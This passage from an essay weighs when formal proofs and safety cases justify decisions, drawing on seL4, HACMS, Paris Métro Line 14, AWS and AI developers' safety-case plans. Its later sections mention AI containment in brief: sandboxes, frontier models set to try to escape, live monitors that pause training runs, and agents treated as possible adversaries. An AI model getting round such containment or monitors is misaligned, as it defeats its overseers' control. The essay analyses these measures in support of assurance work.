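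Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have uncovered the danger and prevented the accident. Because the Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed from the start that it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE handed over the work with more than 40 percent of the hazards still open and another 30 percent unclassified, and the ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted it. The safety case was meant to find such dangers, but it did not lead anyone to remove or insulate the duct before the accident.

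Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander, who study safety engineering, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident than its findings justify, either because the work could not have revealed a problem or because nobody would have acted on one. For example, suppose a manager thinks a system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and every safe system passes a certain review. If one in five unsafe systems also passes, a pass should raise her confidence to 83 percent. If every unsafe system passes, her confidence should stay at 50 percent, regardless of how long the review is.

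The advertising for VIPER was blind in this sense, because it would have read the same whether or not Cohn finished her proof. The verification work itself was not blind, since her proof attempt could fail, and did. For the Shuttle, it is hard to think of any finding short of an accident that would have led managers to abandon their estimate of 1 in 100,000, since they had already seen burned seals and counted them as a margin of safety. The copula is a weaker example, because the banks' modelers had detected the problem and their employers had reasons not to act on it.

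A proof checker has an advantage here because it rejects a false claim no matter how much the developers want to ship. But every system satisfies a vacuous specification, so proving that a system meets one gives the manager no information about that system.

### A kernel and a helicopter

Engineers proved that the C code of the seL4 operating system kernel does only what its specification allows. Proving that the code matched the detailed design revealed 160 bugs, which led them to change the code. Only 16 of those bugs had also turned up in testing, automatic analysis or early use. The engineers also published their assumptions, which for the first proof were that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine code were correct. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

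One of the other assumptions has since failed. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read a kernel's memory. seL4's developers had to add a workaround to the version for those processors, even though the theorems about its code remained true. Because the list of assumptions was public, users could tell which of their guarantees the flaw affected.

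DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested the practical value of such proofs in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. It hired a red team, professional hackers who attack a system at its owner's request, and at the start they easily took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Other researchers then rebuilt the software of the quadcopter and of the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

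On the Little Bird, engineers put seL4 on the computer that passes commands to the flight controls. They left the camera software in an ordinary copy of Linux and confined it to its own compartment. They claimed only that trouble in that compartment would stay there, and did not try to prove that the camera software was safe. The red team had six weeks and started with access to the compartment. They could crash the camera software but could not escape the compartment or disturb the flight.

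Six weeks of failed attacks by one team is limited evidence, like any clean test record. The engineers had also rewritten other parts of the software in languages that rule out memory errors, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the kernel proof. Still, the hackers knew the system well and attacked the exact property the proof covered. DARPA could also compare the results with what a similar team had done to the unprotected quadcopter.

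*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the effort of verifying seL4 at 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code, though the developers believed they could do it again in 8. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack good methods for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time.

### A train without a driver

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with no drivers. Software keeps the trains apart, limits their speed and controls the doors. Developers at Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical part, 86,000 lines of code, with the B method, a form of refinement in which each stage produces statements that engineers must prove before moving on. Tools automatically proved roughly 92 percent of the about 27,800 statements, and the rest took about seven person-months of work.

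Because of the proofs, Matra dropped unit tests, which check each small piece of a program, for the verified software and kept the tests of the whole system. This would have been reckless if the proofs had been as incomplete as VIPER's, but the developers later reported that neither the system tests nor years of service had revealed a bug in the verified part.

The railway's engineers also did much to make the world model accurate. Trains run on a closed track, and glass platform doors keep people off it, a protection the warehouse robot lacks. Trains can also stop safely almost anywhere, unlike aircraft. To guard against compiler or processor faults, the computer carries check codes along with its data and halts the train if they stop matching. The theorem therefore needs few assumptions about the world, and the operator can inspect or enforce most of them.

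### Proofs at Amazon

Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began using formal methods on their designs in 2011. They wrote precise models of how their servers cooperate and had a program examine every possible sequence of events in small versions of those models. In DynamoDB, a database service, this revealed a bug that took 35 steps to appear and had survived testing and design reviews. The engineers fixed the design. This was an unusually thorough search for bugs, but it did not prove the running service correct, because the models were small and did not include the code.

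Since then, AWS has also proved properties of code. Its authorization engine decides whether a user may carry out a requested action, about a billion times per second. Over four years, engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to make the same decisions as the old one. They deployed it in 2024 without incident and reported that it was three times as fast.

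The speed is evidence of a change in practice. Engineers hesitate to optimize code when a mistake could expose a customer's data, and the proof let them check whether an optimization had changed any decision. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, AWS engineers also found that writing specifications made them think more clearly about their designs. For Cedar, a language in which customers write their own access rules, AWS's policy is not to release a new version until its formal model and proofs are up to date.

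AWS also gives customers a tool that determines whether their access rules allow, for example, anyone on the internet to read a file. The tool cannot determine whether the customer should have granted that access. In 2019, an attacker stole data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One kept on AWS. She got a badly configured firewall to send her its credentials, and the bank's access rules allowed the firewall to read the files.

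Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from AWS, which benefits when customers trust it. AWS has paid for such work for more than a decade, and that is better evidence than its descriptions of the results.

### What the successes have in common

The proofs that changed how people operated a system covered narrow properties. They showed that the kernel keeps compartments apart, that trains do not collide, and that the new engine makes the same decisions as the old one. Nobody proved that a helicopter or a cloud service was safe. WASH-1400 and the Shuttle figure, by contrast, were attempts to put a single number on the danger of an entire technology.

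The engineers also designed these systems with a proof in mind. They kept the verified part small, and at AWS they replaced a working engine because it was hard to reason about. VIPER's designers also tried to design for proof and produced a simple chip, but Cohn had to verify it afterwards from incomplete descriptions of an unfamiliar design. Brock and Hunt contrast VIPER with the FM8502, another 1980s processor, whose developers used one logic and one proof checker from the gates upward and then built a verified compiler on top.

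Timing also matters. Matra's developers could not move to the next stage with an unproved statement, and AWS holds back a release of Cedar if its proofs are out of date. In the other cases, the result came too late to prevent the system from being built or used. Manufacturers were already making VIPER chips while Cohn was working on her proofs, dozens of reactors were running when Rasmussen's team calculated their risk, and the Nimrod had been flying for decades before anyone wrote its safety case. A negative answer would have been expensive and embarrassing, and the people asking had already acted as though the answer was positive.

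But these cases are not a fair sample. The failures are famous because people died or lost fortunes, and an inquiry followed. If no Shuttle had ever crashed, few people would know about its 1 in 100,000 figure, although it would have been just as baseless. The successes are known mainly because their developers advertise them. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, 2024) gathers many more, from railways to chip-making machines and cloud security, with testimonies from engineers on several continents, but it is by design a review of successful applications. Projects that ran out of money, or produced a proof that nobody used, rarely appear in either group. Some of them may have had the same features as the successes, including narrow properties, systems designed for proof and the power to block a release. The cases therefore show that formal results can change practice, and suggest how, but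 a company cannot use them to estimate how likely its own project is to succeed.

Surveys avoid part of this problem. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 people about formal methods in the engineering of dependable systems. Most respondents intended to use the methods more than before, which suggests they found them useful, but they did not find them easy to use. The main obstacles were scaling the methods to large systems and a shortage of skills and training. People who answer such a survey are probably more interested in formal methods than most engineers, so engineers in general may view the methods less favorably.

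### Proofs for the computers that run AI

An AI company could apply such proofs to the software around its models. If a kernel or hypervisor (a program that divides one computer among several users) kept its compartments apart, it would confine a model much as seL4 confined the Little Bird's camera. For a 2026 study, RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 23 formal methods experts on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

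Much depends on how the work grows with the size of the program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two findings, mostly from seL4, to estimate that the effort of proof grows with the square of the amount of code. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, then *n* lines take

20 × (*n*/10,000)²

person-years. Firecracker, the 50,000-line program that AWS uses to keep its customers' tasks apart, would take 500. KVM, the 150,000-line hypervisor inside Linux, would take 4,500. All of Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years even at the more favorable rate of 8 for seL4.

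The same analysis predicted that AI would speed up this work by a factor of 3 to 10 over the next few years. That now looks too low, at least for modest properties, since Claude's proofs about 123 libraries took a few weeks. But those theorems rule out crashes and memory errors, while seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does. The square law is also based on very little data, and engineers can often avoid it by dividing a system into parts and verifying only those that enforce a boundary.

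Cheaper proofs would not ensure that anyone uses the verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but few people adopted it. Developers would have to rewrite other programs to call it, because it does not offer the same functions as OpenSSL, the unverified library those programs already use. Code compiled with CompCert can run more slowly, because CompCert omits aggressive optimizations that nobody has verified. Even Firefox's developers, who wanted to use verified cryptographic code, found the style of some of it an obstacle. AI can help with all of these problems by rewriting code and repairing proofs after each change. It can do less about hospitals and water companies reluctant to install any new software, or about shared libraries whose maintainers would bear the cost while everyone else got the benefit.

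People who work on AI security see proofs as one priority among several. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, behind sharing information about incidents and setting permissions for AI agents. The experts had in mind proofs about specific dangerous acts, such as an AI system copying data out of a company without permission. The successful cases were similarly narrow. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents and could gain from such a recommendation, which the paper discloses.

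Funders are moving toward the same targets. ARIA redirected its programme toward secure software and hardware, and Ammann argues that checking has to catch up with AI agents that write more software in an hour than a human team once wrote in months. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, who launched HACMS and is now at RAND, and Byron Cook of AWS discuss extending proofs from infrastructure to guardrails for agents.

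RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives the most concrete plan, describing how to build a data centre that runs AI models under very tight security. RAND recommends stripping every component down to the features it needs and using formal methods on the parts that require the most assurance. It considers this possible with existing technology. But the data centre would have limited outside connections, software that does not change and strict limits on who can enter. Most customers want the opposite, so RAND suggests the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

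## Criteria for relying on a formal result

A company deciding whether to build RAND's data centre, or a manager about to take down a fence, needs to know whether one particular formal result is good enough for one particular decision. The successes and failures so far suggest seven questions to ask, in this order:

1. Does the property exclude the harm at issue?
2. Is every assumption listed, and does someone check, monitor or enforce each one?
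3. Does the proof concern the version that runs?
4. Who has checked the proof, and with what independent tool?
5. Does the number survive the chance that the argument is wrong?
6. What observation would show that the guarantee has failed?
7. Which decision would have gone otherwise without the result?

The order saves work because reading a specification may take an hour, and if it describes the wrong property, nobody needs to spend a month on the proof. A "no" usually means that the team should claim less or add evidence of another kind. But they should not rely on the result at all if the property rules out no harm that matters to the decision, however narrowly they state the claim, or if the harm could follow from an assumption that nobody can check, monitor or enforce.

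### The property and the assumptions

The best judge of a property is someone who knows the harm well and did not write the formula. This reviewer tries to describe a case where the harm occurs even though the formula is satisfied, and can use past incidents to do so. For example, a company whose agent once made fifty payments on a single approval can write out that day as a sequence of events and reject any new rule that would have allowed it. The reviewer can also check whether the formula accepts an obviously bad system, such as a classifier that labels every sign a speed limit.

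If the property covers only part of the harm, a narrower claim may still be useful. The robot's original theorem is about people who stand still, so it could support letting people stand at marked packing stations, but not letting them walk in aisle 4.

A technician can check an assumption before use, and a runtime monitor can check it during use if the warning comes early enough to act on. Enforcing an assumption is better still. For example, the glass doors on a Métro platform keep people off the track, so nobody has to detect them there. It is harder to know whether the list of assumptions is complete. A proof checker can list the axioms a proof uses, but it can't identify conditions the modeler never thought of. People who know the site should therefore read the list. Warehouse cleaners, for example, know that pallets leak. If someone might attack the system, penetration testers should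 read it too.

When an assumption fails this test, engineers can often prove the property again with a weaker one. However, the extra braking distances that weaker assumptions require add up. The robot must brake at 3.2 metres if people may walk, and at about 2.4 metres if the floor may be wet. If both are possible, the robot takes 2.2 seconds to stop, and a person can walk 3.3 metres in that time. It must then brake at 5.7 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy aisle. The company would do better to enforce the dry-floor assumption by halting the robots whenever a brake test measures a deceleration below 2 m/s².

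### The running version and the proof check

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the running program's hash matches the one recorded with the proof, the proof is about that program. If the proof is about source code, someone also has to show that the program was built from that source code.

AI systems make this harder because many companies build on a language model that another company runs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier may update the model without notice. An error rate measured last month may then be wrong. If a theorem about a gatekeeper holds for any agent, even a hostile one, the update does not affect it, which is an advantage of proving things about the software around a model. If a proof concerns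 an older version of the program, the team can repair the proof and check it again, or test what has changed and claim only what those tests support.

Someone other than the proof's author should state the theorem in advance and list the axioms. Engineers who check their own proof for their own use can rely on one proof-checking kernel. A proof from an agent that gains by deceiving them needs at least two current kernels that share as little code as possible. If the proof exists only on paper, the next best evidence is that other people have used it and looked for flaws. Failing this criterion is usually the easiest failure to fix, since checking a formal proof is routine. A gatekeeper should reject the proof until someone has checked it.

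### The number, the warning sign and the decision

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare a safety claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and past forecasts of this kind were wrong 1 time in 20, then the claim is that it will be sunny, and the confidence in that claim is 95 percent. Formal results supply claims, sometimes absolute ones, but the formula of Ord and colleagues shows why the confidence in a claim often matters more.

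The robot's theorem, for instance, rules out all collisions. But suppose the floor is wet one morning in 100, and the morning brake test misses one wet floor in ten. The robots then run on an undetected wet floor about one day in 1,000, and the manager should use that number. If it is too high, the team can lower it by testing the brakes more often or adding a second, independent safeguard, but not by improving the proof.

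People also need to know which signs would reveal a failure before anyone gets hurt. According to the proof, a robot at full speed stops within 1.4 metres of the place where the sensor registered a person. A stop that takes 1.6 metres in a nearly empty aisle does no harm, but it shows that one of the assumptions is false. For a payment agent, the sign would be a bank statement with a higher total than the ledger. Someone with the authority to halt the system has to watch for these signs. Where failure would leave no trace, as with a leak of private data, the team should pay for regular audits or limit how long anyone relies on the result without new evidence.

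The last question guards against probative blindness. The best evidence is a note, written before the proof was finished, of what the team would do if the proof succeeded and if it failed. If the team would remove the fence either way, the theorem may still be true, but it should not count as evidence for doing so, and the manager should check whether the remaining evidence is enough. A team can also ask this question before commissioning a proof.

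### Proof, tests and judgement in one argument

A safety case can record how a proof, some tests and people's judgement together support a decision. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Today a safety case's argument is usually a tree with a claim at the top, such as "people may walk in aisle 4 while the robots are running". Smaller claims beneath it together support it, and the evidence for the smallest claims is at the bottom.

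For the robot, the theorem links the smaller claims to the larger one by proving that if the brakes are strong enough, the sensor is accurate and nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, then no moving robot touches anyone. Tests and measurements support the claims about brakes and sensors. People still have to judge whether the measurements are good enough and whether the tree of claims leaves anything out.

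In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for building these trees. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should imply the larger one, not merely suggest it. This usually forces the team to add a claim that its list is complete, for example that a moving robot touching someone is the only way anyone can get hurt in aisle 4. That claim is false, because a robot could also drop a box on someone. The team then has to deal with falling boxes or narrow the claim at the top.

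Evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of its weight, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim. The weight is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 trial runs without a collision, as a perfectly safe robot certainly would. Against the possibility that it hits someone once in 100 runs, the weight of this evidence is almost exactly 1. Against once in 1,000 runs it is 0.46, and against once in a million it is 0.0005.

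A proof checker's verdict also has a weight as evidence. Lean's kernel accepts the robot's proof whether the floor is wet or dry, so its acceptance has a weight of 0 for the claim that the floor is dry. For the claim that the theorem follows from its assumptions, the weight is close to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements over exact figures. In their example, testers had validated, using an earlier version of the system, the program that judges test results. The requirements had since changed, so the evidence was worthless.

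### Doubts

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a reason to doubt the case. It may be a weakness in the evidence, such as the lack of a brake test at night, or evidence that a claim is false, such as a long skid mark. The team searches for defeaters, records each one, and either shows that it is mistaken or changes the system or the argument. Some doubts will remain, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider the case good enough when the team has made a conscious decision about each one and no credible doubt would change the conclusion.

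Scoring an assurance case by the number of doubts resolved can mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that a team has resolved 18 of the 20 doubts it found. A team that thought of only three doubts and resolved them all would score 3|3, which looks better.

Assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case has its own problems. If the top claim needs every smaller claim and they are independent, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues applied this to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. To reach 95 percent confidence with only seven components, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each, which they expect to be very hard to achieve. If a proof made one of the seven certain, the other six would still need 99.1 percent each. A formal result helps much more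 when it replaces many uncertain claims at once. The seL4 proof did this on the Little Bird, where nobody had to argue that each part of the camera software was harmless. More elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety case can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway that found this problem in all 12 methods it examined.

### Safety cases that only confirm

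The people who write a safety case usually work for an organization that wants to use the system, and they know which conclusion their employer prefers. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong in this way. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns that safety cases for AI could make the same mistake if their main argument is that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and firing birds at it is only one step in showing that it is safe. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

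Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy for this danger is a countercase, in which a second team argues that the system is unsafe. The second team has the easier task because it needs only one strong defeater. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to look for defeaters.

This works against honest blind spots, but not if the organization ignores what the second team finds. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He thought the underlying problem was the companies' culture, not specific rules. The blogger thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. The objection is therefore right about incentives. No format for arguments removes them, although a proof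 checker's verdict does not depend on them.

### How AI developers use safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research agenda. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

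On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with its agents, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such a case will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

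The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical guidelines. Developers would review training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models, and keep unalterable records of agents' actions. A live monitor would automatically pause a run if a model misbehaved. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

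thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the guidelines for staff. People would write dissents that imagine how the run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. The developers would also have to account for the risks that remain. thezvi considers the full list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is the reliance on enumerating risks, which is also the weak point of any list of ways a robot can hurt someone. thezvi would also count a blocked or abandoned attempt at misbehavior as an incident. This is the same reasoning as treating a long stop in an empty aisle as a failure.

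OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") explains that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed an industry-wide rule requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. One basis for the levels would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

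Formal results seem to play only a small part so far. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence for an AI safety case, alongside tests, expert opinion and data from use. None of the measures that The Indian Express and thezvi list is a proof. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that existing verification methods cannot feasibly scale to give meaningful guarantees about models of this size.

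Containment is the most promising use for proofs. OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes and virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to escape. A proof like the one for the seL4 microkernel would also cover escape routes that those models had not found, but only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

### The questions applied to four results

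The table applies the questions to four formal results, each paired with a decision someone might base on it. A dash marks a question that an earlier answer made unnecessary.

| | Warehouse robot | Certified image classifier | Spending limit on an agent | Debate theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Let people walk in aisle 4 | Let a car act on the signs it sees | Let an agent book a family's holiday | Let an AI agent do safety research with few human checks |
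| Property | Covers walkers if the robot brakes at 3.2 metres or more | Covers small changes to an image, but not a label that was wrong to begin with | Covers overspending, but not bad purchases | Covers most answers, but not every dishonest one |
| Assumptions | Staff test the brakes each morning, and cameras monitor a ban on running | – | The payment provider enforces the limit on each card | Nobody has a robust way to check that training has reached the best play |
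| Version | The hash matches, and the proof allows for the delay between sensor readings | – | Only the program that checks the proofs can issue payments | – |
| Proof check | One kernel | – | Two kernels, because the agent supplies the proofs | – |
| Number | An unnoticed wet floor about one day in 1,000 | – | Doubt about the provider outweighs doubt about the proof | – |
| Sign of failure | A stop longer than 1.4 metres | – | A bank statement above the ledger | – |
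| Effect on the decision | The fence comes down | – | The family stops approving each payment | – |
| Verdict | Rely on it while the brake tests pass | Do not rely on it for this | Rely on it for the total only | Do not rely on it for this |

The two negative verdicts are about the decisions, not the theorems. The certificates can still help an engineer choose between two classifiers. According to the National Academies report, shifts such as a change in the weather are more relevant for a car on the road. Engineers often cannot describe these shifts as simple changes to an image. The debate theorem is likewise a good reason to study one training method before another. That decision needs much less support because a mistake would waste only some research time.

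The proof of the spending limit meets every criterion, but the family might not need it. If they put 2,000 euros in a prepaid account with no overdraft, the agent cannot spend more, even without a theorem about the agent or the ledger. The proof helps when the agent can commit money before it is charged. For example, an agent could reserve three hotels that all charge on arrival, and the balance would not change until the bills came. The contract's limit on total commitments rules this out.

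### Are the criteria too strict?

Ordinary engineering relies on much less than full answers to all seven questions. Most programmers use compilers that nobody has verified, and few lift passengers could list the assumptions behind the brakes. A company that had to answer every question in full for every result might give up on proofs and use only tests. The same doubts about relevance, assumptions and versions would apply to those tests, but people would be less likely to write them down.

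An assessor should ask every question but vary how much evidence is enough. Safety engineers already do this. One standard grades systems from 1 to 4 by how much safety depends on them, and another grades aircraft software from E to A. For a lower grade, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a weaker claim or evidence that takes less work to produce, such as human review of the code instead of automated analysis, but they would not drop a claim that the argument needs. They also suggest claiming less when confidence is too low. A team that is 90 percent sure its system reaches grade 3 might, with some further work, become 99 percent sure that it is better than grade 2, which may be enough for the decision.

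Stakes are the easier factor to judge. Suppose an agent buys office snacks with a limit of 50 euros, and there is a 1 percent chance that the limit fails and costs the company another 50. The expected loss is 50 cents, which pays for half a minute of an engineer's time at 60 euros an hour, so running a second kernel is not worthwhile. If the same software controls a company's payroll, the potential loss is large enough to justify a week of checking.

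A formal result needs stronger support when there is an adversary, even if the stakes are the same, because an adversary looks for the rare case in which an assumption fails. A team can trust a proof about its own scheduling software if a single kernel has checked it and it rests on a short list of assumptions. A gatekeeper that restrains a capable AI agent needs enforced assumptions and independent checks, because after the Hugging Face breach, developers cannot safely assume that the agent is not an adversary.

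Published standards for cars and aircraft software set out how much rigor each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could write such a standard. For now, the company that wants to train or release a model also decides how much evidence is enough.
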